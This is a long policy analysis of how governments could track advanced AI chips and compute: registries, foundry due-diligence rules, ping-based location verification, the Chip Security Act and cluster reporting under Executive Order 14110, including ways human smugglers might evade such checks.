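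The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry and that they sample at random from the whole registry. If an owner fools them half the time, they need 600 checks instead of 300. A random sample of 300 chips could be spread across hundreds of buildings in dozens of countries, so inspectors will be tempted to check 300 chips in one hall instead. That would be much cheaper, but the results would apply only to that hall.

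Registrars can save effort by focusing checks where fraud is likely. If the five largest owners hold 70% of the entries and all the false ones belong to other owners, the false share among those others is about 3.3%, and about 90 checks among them give the same 95% chance of finding one. This saving depends on the largest owners having no false entries, so some inspections should still go to them.

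Surprise matters as much as the size of an inspection. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and that negotiators are trying to add to the annual defence bill, would require a security mechanism for exported chips. One option it lists is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not require random visits, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. An owner could also borrow chips for the day. Rehman writes as a layperson, but nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, and the random sample described above is worthless if the owner knows which entries the inspector has drawn.

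### How records go wrong

Cryptographic identifiers make copying harder, but an owner with unlimited time and physical access to the chip may be able to bypass them. Convergence Analysis concluded that security features on chips were difficult to build and probably possible to bypass, and did not expect the American government to require them. Even without tampering, an owner can use a server in the inspected building to pass the inspector's random number over the internet to the real chip in another country and send back a genuine signature. To prevent this, the inspector would have to disconnect the server from the internet first, or open it to check that the chip is inside.

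The registry also has to cover chips sold before it opened. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a smuggler caught with an unregistered chip could claim it was one of those. To prevent this, the registry needs the serial numbers of old chips, which the makers should have, and the names of the first buyers. Officials could then ask each buyer to declare what it still holds and where the rest went. Memories and paperwork will have gaps, so some old chips will never be accounted for. Old chips matter less as they age, and OHGOOD would eventually drop obsolete models from the register.

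Brokers are harder to deal with. According to CNAS, Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they work with several distributors, use shell companies based abroad, and label shipments as tea or toys. A registry would require an entry for every link in such a chain, but a shell company can file entries that look correct for a few months and then dissolve, so the trail would end at an owner that no longer exists. Sellers should therefore also bear the duty. A distributor that stays liable until its buyer has installed the chips at a real address has a reason to ask who the buyer is.

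Repairs create thousands of small accidental errors in a registry, which can hide deliberate false reports. When a data centre returns a faulty chip to its maker, it receives a replacement with a different identifier. If nobody reports the swap, the registry lists a chip the owner no longer has and omits the one in the server. An owner of 10,000 chips who scraps 2% a year could also report 200 working chips as broken, enough to fill 25 servers, without arousing suspicion. A registry could keep a chip's record open until the maker or a licensed recycler confirmed receiving the broken chip.

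Officials have to do all this with limited money. CNAS put BIS's budget at $191 million in June 2025, when the White House was asking for $313 million, and found that enforcement funding had shrunk in real terms. Convergence Analysis points out that a president could order BIS to create a registry but would normally need Congress to fund it.

### The duty that begins at the foundry

American law already imposes something like a registration duty at the start of the chip supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, applies to foundries, which make chips that other companies design, and to the firms that package the chips. They have had to comply since 31 January 2025.

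BIS wrote the rule because designers could mislead foundries. A customer could order a chip with slightly fewer transistors than would arouse suspicion, then have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. The foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design. In the best-known failure, TSMC made chips for a Chinese company called Sophgo, and the chips turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

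The presumption that a chip belongs in the upper controlled grade covers any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one. A foundry can see which process it used, so it doesn't need to trust anyone for this. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is trusted. BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers from Taiwan and certain other countries can also count as "authorised" if they agree to extra reporting. Since 13 April 2026 they must have applied for approval too, and the status runs out 180 days after they apply.
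- The foundry verifies the finished chip itself.
- A packaging company on another BIS list confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

For authorised designers, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name and address, the product names, the quantity sold and a vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination or whether somebody seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it must investigate before going ahead.

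These reports resemble the first two entries in a chip's record, but they give quantities by product, so they can't identify an individual chip or show where it went next. Foundries also need not file them on chips they make for approved designers such as Nvidia, so BIS could not add up the reports to find out how many AI chips exist. The reports do give BIS details on newer and less familiar customers, which are useful in a search for front companies.

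In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that a Trump administration announcement in May 2025 had left it unclear whether foundries had to comply at all, Tom's Hardware reports. The November 2026 rule settled the matter by keeping the presumption and tightening it. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains that designers can no longer use the foundry's or the packager's verification if they or their ultimate parent company are based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia and ordering chips just under the transistor limit. It also affects honest firms. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and small designers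 without approved status were the main users of this verification.

### Reach beyond American borders

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and many change hands between companies that have never done business in the United States. American law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of American technology or software listed by BIS, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. When a dealer in Singapore sells a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip to a company in Thailand, the sale may need a licence from Washington.

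A global registry could use the same legal basis. BIS would tell every holder of a covered chip to report its sale, and would threaten to cut off those who refused from American supply chains, including future chips. Convergence Analysis calls this a drastic expansion of current law. American companies already report transfers of some sensitive goods, such as defence equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a deal with each other.

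The law has since moved closer to that point. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule covers later transfers and changes of use inside a foreign country, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the same five countries in South-East Asia and Latin America, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter or reseller reports the shipment. BIS will therefore collect some of the records a registry would need, but only for particular countries and buyers.

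Allied governments have good reasons to object to the rest. An American agency would hold a list of the computing power owned by their companies, universities and perhaps armed forces, and their firms would have to file paperwork with the US government to sell hardware to a neighbour. Convergence Analysis expected substantial resistance over American power and surveillance, and the response to the AI Diffusion Rule suggests it was right. American partners and allies protested against the rule, as did industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The tone has not softened since, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

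The threat of exclusion is also weakest against the buyers who matter most, because a company that already gets its chips through smugglers loses little when Nvidia refuses to deal with it. An American registry would probably record allied data centres quite well but contain little information about Huawei's chips in China. Allies might accept the registry more readily if each government kept its own records and shared only what it had agreed to share.

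### Who may read the registry

OHGOOD would make everything public by default. Outsiders could then spot errors, such as a registered data centre that is really an empty field, and the registrar would have no confidential data to protect. OHGOOD's supporters point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Chips, however, are much easier to steal than reactors. A server with eight chips at $40,000 each holds $320,000 worth of hardware and fits in a van, so a public list of addresses would help thieves as well as researchers.

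Companies would have reason to resist a public registry, because competitors could see from an order for 50,000 chips that a developer is preparing a large training run, perhaps a year before the model appears. The registrar could publish totals by country after a delay and keep individual records private. Approved researchers could apply to see more, as they do with census data. This would lose some of the benefit of public scrutiny, but an ownership record is useful mainly because an inspector can check it.

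How much a registry affects personal privacy depends mainly on which chips it covers. Sastry and colleagues ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the records, and whether small consumers could be exempt. They also note that governments already track people's border crossings and many payments. American businesses, for example, must report cash receipts of more than $10,000. If a registry covers only data-centre chips, nearly all its entries will name companies, and the only personal details will be those of a few contacts and controlling shareholders. Adding powerful gaming cards would bring in the names and home addresses of a great many gamers in order to catch the rare buyer who acquires very large numbers of cards.

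A buyer could use gaming cards in place of data-centre chips, since about three RTX 4090s match an H100 on paper. A registry can be used to watch for bulk purchases without listing every gamer. Under OHGOOD's rules for low-risk sales, the shop would record that a card had left the register and keep an order number, which investigators could trace if the card later turned up in a data centre. Auditors would check the shops that sold the most. Someone who bought one card from each of 3,000 shops would get past them and have roughly the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

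## Checking where registered chips are

A registry entry gives the address that the chip's owner filed, but the chip can be moved the next day. Keeping the registry accurate therefore requires location verification, meaning any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is.

The US government has long had this problem with exported goods. The title of GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, says that checks after shipment provide only "limited assurance" about goods with both civil and military uses. AI chips are especially hard to follow, for two reasons that the researcher Jacob Feldgoise gave in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Factories outside the United States make the chips, so American police and customs officers have fewer chances to intervene. The chips also change hands several times before reaching their users,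 and someone could divert them at any sale.

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. These methods have led to prosecutions, but Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

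How precise a check must be depends on its purpose. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether somebody has violated export controls. For this, an official may only need to know that a chip is outside China, so CNAS asked chip designers to give owners a way to prove this. A registrar who wants every address to be correct needs a much more precise measurement.

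### Five methods and four criteria

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The report compares the available methods on four criteria, which are roughly: verifiability (a regulator can confirm the result), accuracy (the location is precise enough to act on), security (the owner cannot fake the result) and repeatability (the regulator can repeat the check as often as needed).

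CSET sorts the methods into five categories, one of which, geolocation, has three main types. The table adds an obvious weakness of each.

| Method | How it works | Weakness | Meets all four criteria, according to CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chips | Slow and expensive, and requires access to the building | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Shows that the owner has the chip, but not where it normally runs | No |
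| Video inspection | The owner shows the servers on camera | The owner chooses what the camera shows | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the chips installed at a site | The owner controls the computers that run it | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | Signals are weak indoors, and a transmitter can imitate them | No |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's position comes from the networks it connects to | The owner can route traffic through another country | No |
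| Geolocation by ping | A trusted server times the chip's reply | The location is approximate, and the chip must keep a key secret | Yes |

All the rejected methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Mail-in inspection, for example, can confirm that an owner has the chips without confirming where they are kept. A smuggler with a thousand chips in Shenzhen could send the few that an inspector asked for to an office in Kuala Lumpur and post them from there. The inspector would receive genuine chips with the right serial numbers, and could return them to Kuala Lumpur without learning that they were kept in Shenzhen.

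Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, which doesn't use geographic location. Systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present, so a thief would have to move the whole group to keep the confirmations going. These checks would reveal the removal of three servers from a hall of three hundred, and they disclose less about the owner than an address does. But they would miss a company that shipped the entire hall abroad. They would also miss smugglers who set up a new cluster, because its systems would have no earlier neighbours to check for.

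### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based verification relies on signals taking time to travel. The regulator, or somebody it trusts, places servers called landmarks at known locations. A landmark runs a timed version of the signature test that an inspector would use to identify a chip. It sends the chip a random number, which the owner can't predict and so can't answer in advance, and measures how long the chip takes to return the number signed with its secret key.

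Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The landmark can therefore calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign.

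The owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't as easily make it seem closer. This defeats the relay trick that could fool a visiting inspector, because a reply relayed through another country would arrive late. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay as harder to fake than GPS, although it is much less precise. The 2024 report, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), helped launch the idea of using delay to locate chips.

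Radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light travels through fibre, so a well-funded evader could speed up a chip's replies by building a chain of radio links. A cautious regulator would therefore use the radio speed in the formula, so that a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km instead of 1,000 km.

Such a rough answer is more useful when the landmark is far from the country to be ruled out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, and farther from the Chinese mainland. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in either place, even if the signal travels at the speed of radio. The reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia, though, so it can't confirm the address in a registry. A landmark in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese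 border, would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed.

A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If a chip in the next building takes 30 milliseconds to reply because the line is busy, the formula can only place it within 3,000 km. The landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which has the least unnecessary delay.

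Using several landmarks can narrow the area. If two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and the chip's replies show it is within 1,000 km of one and 800 km of the other, it must be where the two circles overlap. That area is about 300 km across at its widest and nearly 1,000 km long, and a third landmark to one side would shorten it. Extra landmarks can also expose a copied key. If replies received within a few seconds of each other had given the same two landmarks limits of 800 km and 500 km, the circles would not meet. No single chip could have sent both replies, so at least two devices would have to hold the same key.

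Even a dense network of landmarks leaves some uncertainty. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy can place a chip in a metropolitan area, but finding the building still requires a visit.

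### Copied keys and silent chips

A ping locates the device that holds the key, which may not be the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then load the key onto a cheap computer at the approved address, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in another country. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Before relying on this method, a regulator would need it to work on hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, including chips that had aged or were running hot.

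An evader with less skill could disconnect the chip from the internet. A missing reply would attract attention, but honest owners' chips may also fail to reply because they are in storage, under repair or behind strict firewalls. Suppose 1% of a million registered chips have gone to forbidden places and none of them reply, while another 3% don't reply for innocent reasons. The regulator would have 40,000 missing replies to explain, and three-quarters of those chips would be where they should be. It would need to set rules on how long a chip may go without replying and what its owner must do when it stops replying.

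A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A server in Malaysia can pass every location test while a Chinese company rents it over the internet.

### What the checks would cost

CSET compared the two methods that met its criteria, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. It estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, Feldgoise told Tavenner. CSET therefore favours a ping system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

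The main reason is probably scale, and invented figures can show how it works:

cost per diverted chip detected = cost of checking one chip ÷ (share of chips diverted × chance that the check catches a diverted chip)

Suppose a ping system costs $5 million a year and covers 100,000 chips, or $50 a chip. If 1% of the chips have been diverted and the system catches half of those, each detection costs $50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $10,000. A $20,000 inspection visit that checks 100 chips costs $200 a chip, so even if it catches 90% of diverted chips, each detection costs about $22,000. With a million chips, the same servers can handle most of the extra work, so the cost per detection falls towards $1,000 for pings but hardly changes for inspections.

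CSET's ten million scenarios all come from one model, so its result is less overwhelming than that number suggests. The result holds across the range of values CSET tried, but the model may leave out some ways of cheating. If smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, the chance that a ping catches them would fall towards zero, however little the ping cost.

Estimates of the total cost differ. In 2024, IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET describes the cost as feasible "but non-trivial". Either way, the cost is small compared with the value of the chips, but the server budget would not cover investigators to follow up on what the servers found.

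CSET expects location checks to give BIS leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The total amount of smuggling is also unknown, so BIS would struggle to tell whether a drop in detections meant less smuggling or better evasion.

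### Who would run the system

A ping shows where a chip is, but someone has to compare that with where it should be, so IAPS suggested combining the method with a central chip registry. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and report any chip found elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. If the duty passed to each new owner instead, a smuggler's shell company would be responsible for reporting itself. The single body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

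CSET would have a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would also let companies choose their own methods at first so that industry could test them, and BIS could mandate the best ones later. But during the trial period, smugglers could send their chips through whichever company had chosen the weakest method.

BIS has already written location checks into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the rule's authorisation for trusted foreign data centres, which required applicants to be able to verify that their chips had not left the approved country. The authorisation named delay-based checks as one possible method.

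### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025. The original text, on the website of the House China Select Committee, covered chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List and a related entry, 3A001.z. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also lists 4A090, the entry for computers that contain such chips.

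The text changed several times over the following year:

| Version | What the chip would need | Deadline for the Commerce Department to require it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | A software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism for verifying location | 180 days after enactment |
| August 2025 amendment | A mechanism that permits location verification with technology feasible at enactment | One year |
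| March 2026, House committee | One of about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits and pings, that reliably shows illegal diversion | One year |
| June 2026 amendment | A mechanism that allows reliable verification of illegal diversion | One year |

PolicyRisk's summary of the bill gives the original deadline of 180 days. The longer deadline is in both the August amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) and the June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

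The later versions would be easier to comply with, because a company would have to show whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern" but would not necessarily have to know its exact position. A ping from a few hundred kilometres away can often show this. The versions from August 2025 and March 2026 also limit the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Read literally, this would prevent the Commerce Department from requiring a method that engineers perfected later, such as hardware fingerprints.

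The choice of mechanisms could weaken the law much more. Another draft, on the House Rules Committee's website, adds examples to the definition, including periodic audits and certifications by an American company or its subsidiaries. A certification is only as reliable as the checks the company made before signing it. Rehman also points out that the committee's version of March 2026 requires only one of the methods it lists, and the Commerce Department decides which. Rehman's objection to predictable audits therefore matters most if the department chooses audits. Pings largely avoid the problem, because a landmark can send them at random hours every day at almost no cost.

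Under the original bill, export licence holders would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering to the government, and the Commerce Department would have spent a year assessing further security mechanisms, according to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*. PolicyRisk notes that the department could also have kept a record of every covered chip's current location and end user, in effect a chip registry limited to exports, and could have required licence holders to supply the information.

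None of the versions in the table would cover every chip already abroad. The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays with its current owner. A firmware update could add ping checks to older models, but owners with something to hide would be the least likely to install it.

Congress has come close to passing the Act but has not yet passed it. On 8 December 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to the Busan newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The negotiators may have changed the June wording. The House Rules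 Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. However, an earlier version of the defence bill passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212, after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Techkoll mentions fears that congressional leaders will now tie the bill to a temporary budget measure.

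### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, they never put it in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The account rests on Foster's recollection of private talks.

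Nvidia's own software is better evidence. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "non-U.S. neocloud providers" to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses servers' operating data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors for on-site checks (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

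That announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible when owners cooperate, but it is still fair to call them untested against smugglers. The 100,000 chips are a small fraction of those in use, and their operators had agreed to run the software. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies, so a front company could claim to be buying servers for its own use. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants a third party to prevent.

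### Fears of back doors

Some opponents worry mainly that the checks might also allow back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's security, or kill switches, which let somebody disable a device remotely. The American tracking proposals seem to have fuelled concern in China, where the authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer objects that neither the Act nor the method of timing a chip's reply requires a back door or a kill switch.

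Supporters of the Act also had to answer comparisons with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and whose keys it could have obtained. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that data-centre operators already monitor the power use and temperature of every GPU, which could reveal more about their work than a rough location does. It also says that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The original bill, however, would have let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where each chip was.

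A location check gives nobody control over a chip, so comparing it to a kill switch is technically wrong. Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry, because the check needs firmware that responds to an outside server, and chipmakers can change firmware through updates. A buyer who accepts the check must trust that Washington will not ask Nvidia to add something more intrusive later. Publishing the code and letting outsiders examine each update would help, though probably not enough to satisfy Beijing. A government that remained suspicious could order its data centres to block the pings, and BIS would then know only that the chips there had stopped responding.

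## Reporting computing power held on one's own premises

A location check works only on registered chips. For rented chips, a government can also demand the cloud provider's contract, payment records and count of the machines in use. An organisation that runs servers on its own premises shares no comparable records with anyone after the hardware is delivered, so officials have to find the cluster themselves unless the organisation reports it.

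The biggest owners, such as Google and Meta, are easy to track because their financial filings show roughly how much they spend on the chips they use to train models. Mid-sized private companies are harder to track. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the export controls of October 2022, but few people abroad paid much attention until DeepSeek, the AI company it founded, became famous. The cluster was equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 American order. Armed forces are harder still, because they can classify sites and are usually exempt from civilian reporting rules.

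### What an owner would file

Combining the 2023 order with researchers' proposals gives a report roughly like this:

| Item | Who knows it best | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation, controlling owners and a named contact | Chip owner | Send questions, legal papers or an urgent order |
| Address and power supply | Building operator | Compare it with permits and grid records |
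| Number and model of chips, and total capacity | Chip owner | Compare it with sales records |
| Speed of the network between servers | Chip owner | Judge whether the chips could train one large model together |
| Main use | Chip owner | Decide which sites deserve a closer look |
| Large training runs planned | Developer | Ask about safety before the run begins |

Many chip owners rent space in a data centre run by another company. The landlord knows how much electricity the tenant uses but may never see inside the tenant's locked cage. If both have to report, officials get two reports that should agree, and an owner who wants to hide chips needs the landlord to help or keep quiet.

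The named contact matters because, as *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out, most legal action begins with delivering legal papers to someone who can accept them. Company registers require each firm to name such an agent. The paper proposes a register of AI models with only general information about the hardware, but much of the design would suit clusters too. The register would ask for as little information as possible and set no safety standards. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and those who failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

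Reporting hardware twice a year is too infrequent, because a fast-moving owner could build an entire cluster between two reports. In 2024, by its own account, Elon Musk's company xAI installed about 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in around four months. Requiring owners to report any large change within a month, say one of more than 10% of capacity, would solve most of this problem without making them report every broken server.

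Governments already make people report dangerous things they keep for their own use. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins, laboratories disclose what they handle, who has access and how they secure it. McKernon and colleagues note that inspectors then confirm the details and officials check the backgrounds of key staff. The program is a closer precedent for reporting private clusters than a vehicle register is, but it covers only substances listed because they're dangerous, while most large clusters do ordinary commercial work.

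### Notice before training

Capacity reports show what an owner could train. Some proposals would also require notice of planned training runs, which the 2023 Asterisk article called preregistration. A developer would declare the model it planned to train, the safety measures in place, how the previous version had performed in tests, and which tests it would run on the new one. The developer, the data centre or both could file the notice.

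Timing is the main difficulty. A cluster at the 2023 order's threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The Asterisk article called for enforcement within weeks or months, unlike the antitrust case against the Bell telephone company, which took about a decade. Even weeks could be too slow for a 29-day run unless officials knew about it beforehand. McKernon and colleagues' register would require an entry only before a model's release, so officials would have time to examine the model but not to question the training.

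The European Union already imposes a limited duty of this kind. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so most should know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. But the notice is about the model and doesn't give the Commission a list of clusters.

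Developers also change their plans. They extend promising runs, abandon bad ones and add stages of training, so a notice filed in advance may describe a model the developer never trains. Officials would have to accept honest revisions, and a dishonest developer could then explain a false estimate as a change of plans.

### Registering buildings

A government could register buildings instead of chips. The register would cover any data centre with a power supply above 1 megawatt, whatever equipment it held. One megawatt is enough for roughly 780 to 920 H100-equivalents.

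The main advantage of registering buildings is that it can start before the chips arrive. Owners need a year or more to build a large data centre and connect it to the grid, but they can fill it with servers in weeks. Many cryptocurrency mines have large power supplies and no advanced chips, and several mining companies have converted sites for AI. A chip registry would not record such a site until its first chips were delivered. A building register would also cover sites full of smuggled chips, or of Huawei chips that an American registry had never recorded.

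But it would reveal very little about what the machines can do. Ten megawatts might supply a cluster for training AI models or a bank's ordinary servers, and officials couldn't tell which from the form. An owner could also stay under the threshold by using several buildings of 900 kilowatts each. xAI's building in Memphis had been a factory, so it wouldn't have appeared on a list of data centres until the company declared the change of use.

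Having both registers allows a check that neither permits alone. Suppose an owner declares 8,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, they need 10.2 megawatts, and cooling and other losses might add 30%, for a total of about 13.3. If the site actually draws 20 megawatts, the owner has 6.7 to explain. That would be enough for about 4,000 more H100s with their cooling:

6.7 MW ÷ 1.3 ÷ 10.2 kW per server × 8 chips ≈ 4,000 chips

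The explanation may well be storage or older servers, which an inspector could confirm in an afternoon.

A 1-megawatt threshold would give officials a manageable list in most countries. The British government estimated in 2025 that such a threshold would cover 182 commercial data centres, run by 64 operators. The worldwide number is less certain. The International Energy Agency put data centres' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 47,000 megawatts. That would supply 47,000 sites drawing one megawatt each, but very large sites use much of the total, so the number of sites above the threshold is probably far lower. Only some of those would hold AI clusters. At the end of 2025, the chips belonging to owners other than the five largest could have filled at most about 6,300 one-megawatt sites.

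### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

The main precedent for reporting privately held compute is section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) as *EO 14110*. It required the Commerce Department to impose two reporting duties. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything.

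The order's thresholds for computing power, 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, were to apply only until the department set its own. A cluster's machines also had to be in a single data centre and "transitively" connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. This meant that a machine was part of the cluster if it could reach the others through a chain of such links.

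The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the armed forces. The Act gives the government broad powers to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what American industry can do. The penalty for wilful refusal is at most a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is less than the price of one H100, so only the threat of prison would worry a large company.

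On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Act forbids publishing the results unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders can't tell how many clusters the companies declared.

### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

BIS set out a permanent system in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had carried out a covered activity or planned to carry one out within the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 more days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped all covered activity would keep confirming this for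 seven more quarters.

The proposal kept the order's thresholds for computing power but changed the test for a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. Two neighbouring buildings with 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below the order's threshold at 16-bit precision, but they could count as one cluster under the proposal. The draft still referred to "data center networking", so owners could dispute whether cables between sites counted. It also didn't specify whether the speed applied to each link or to all of a machine's links together. A server with eight links of 200 gigabits per second would be below the minimum speed if each link were measured separately, but far above it if the links were added together.

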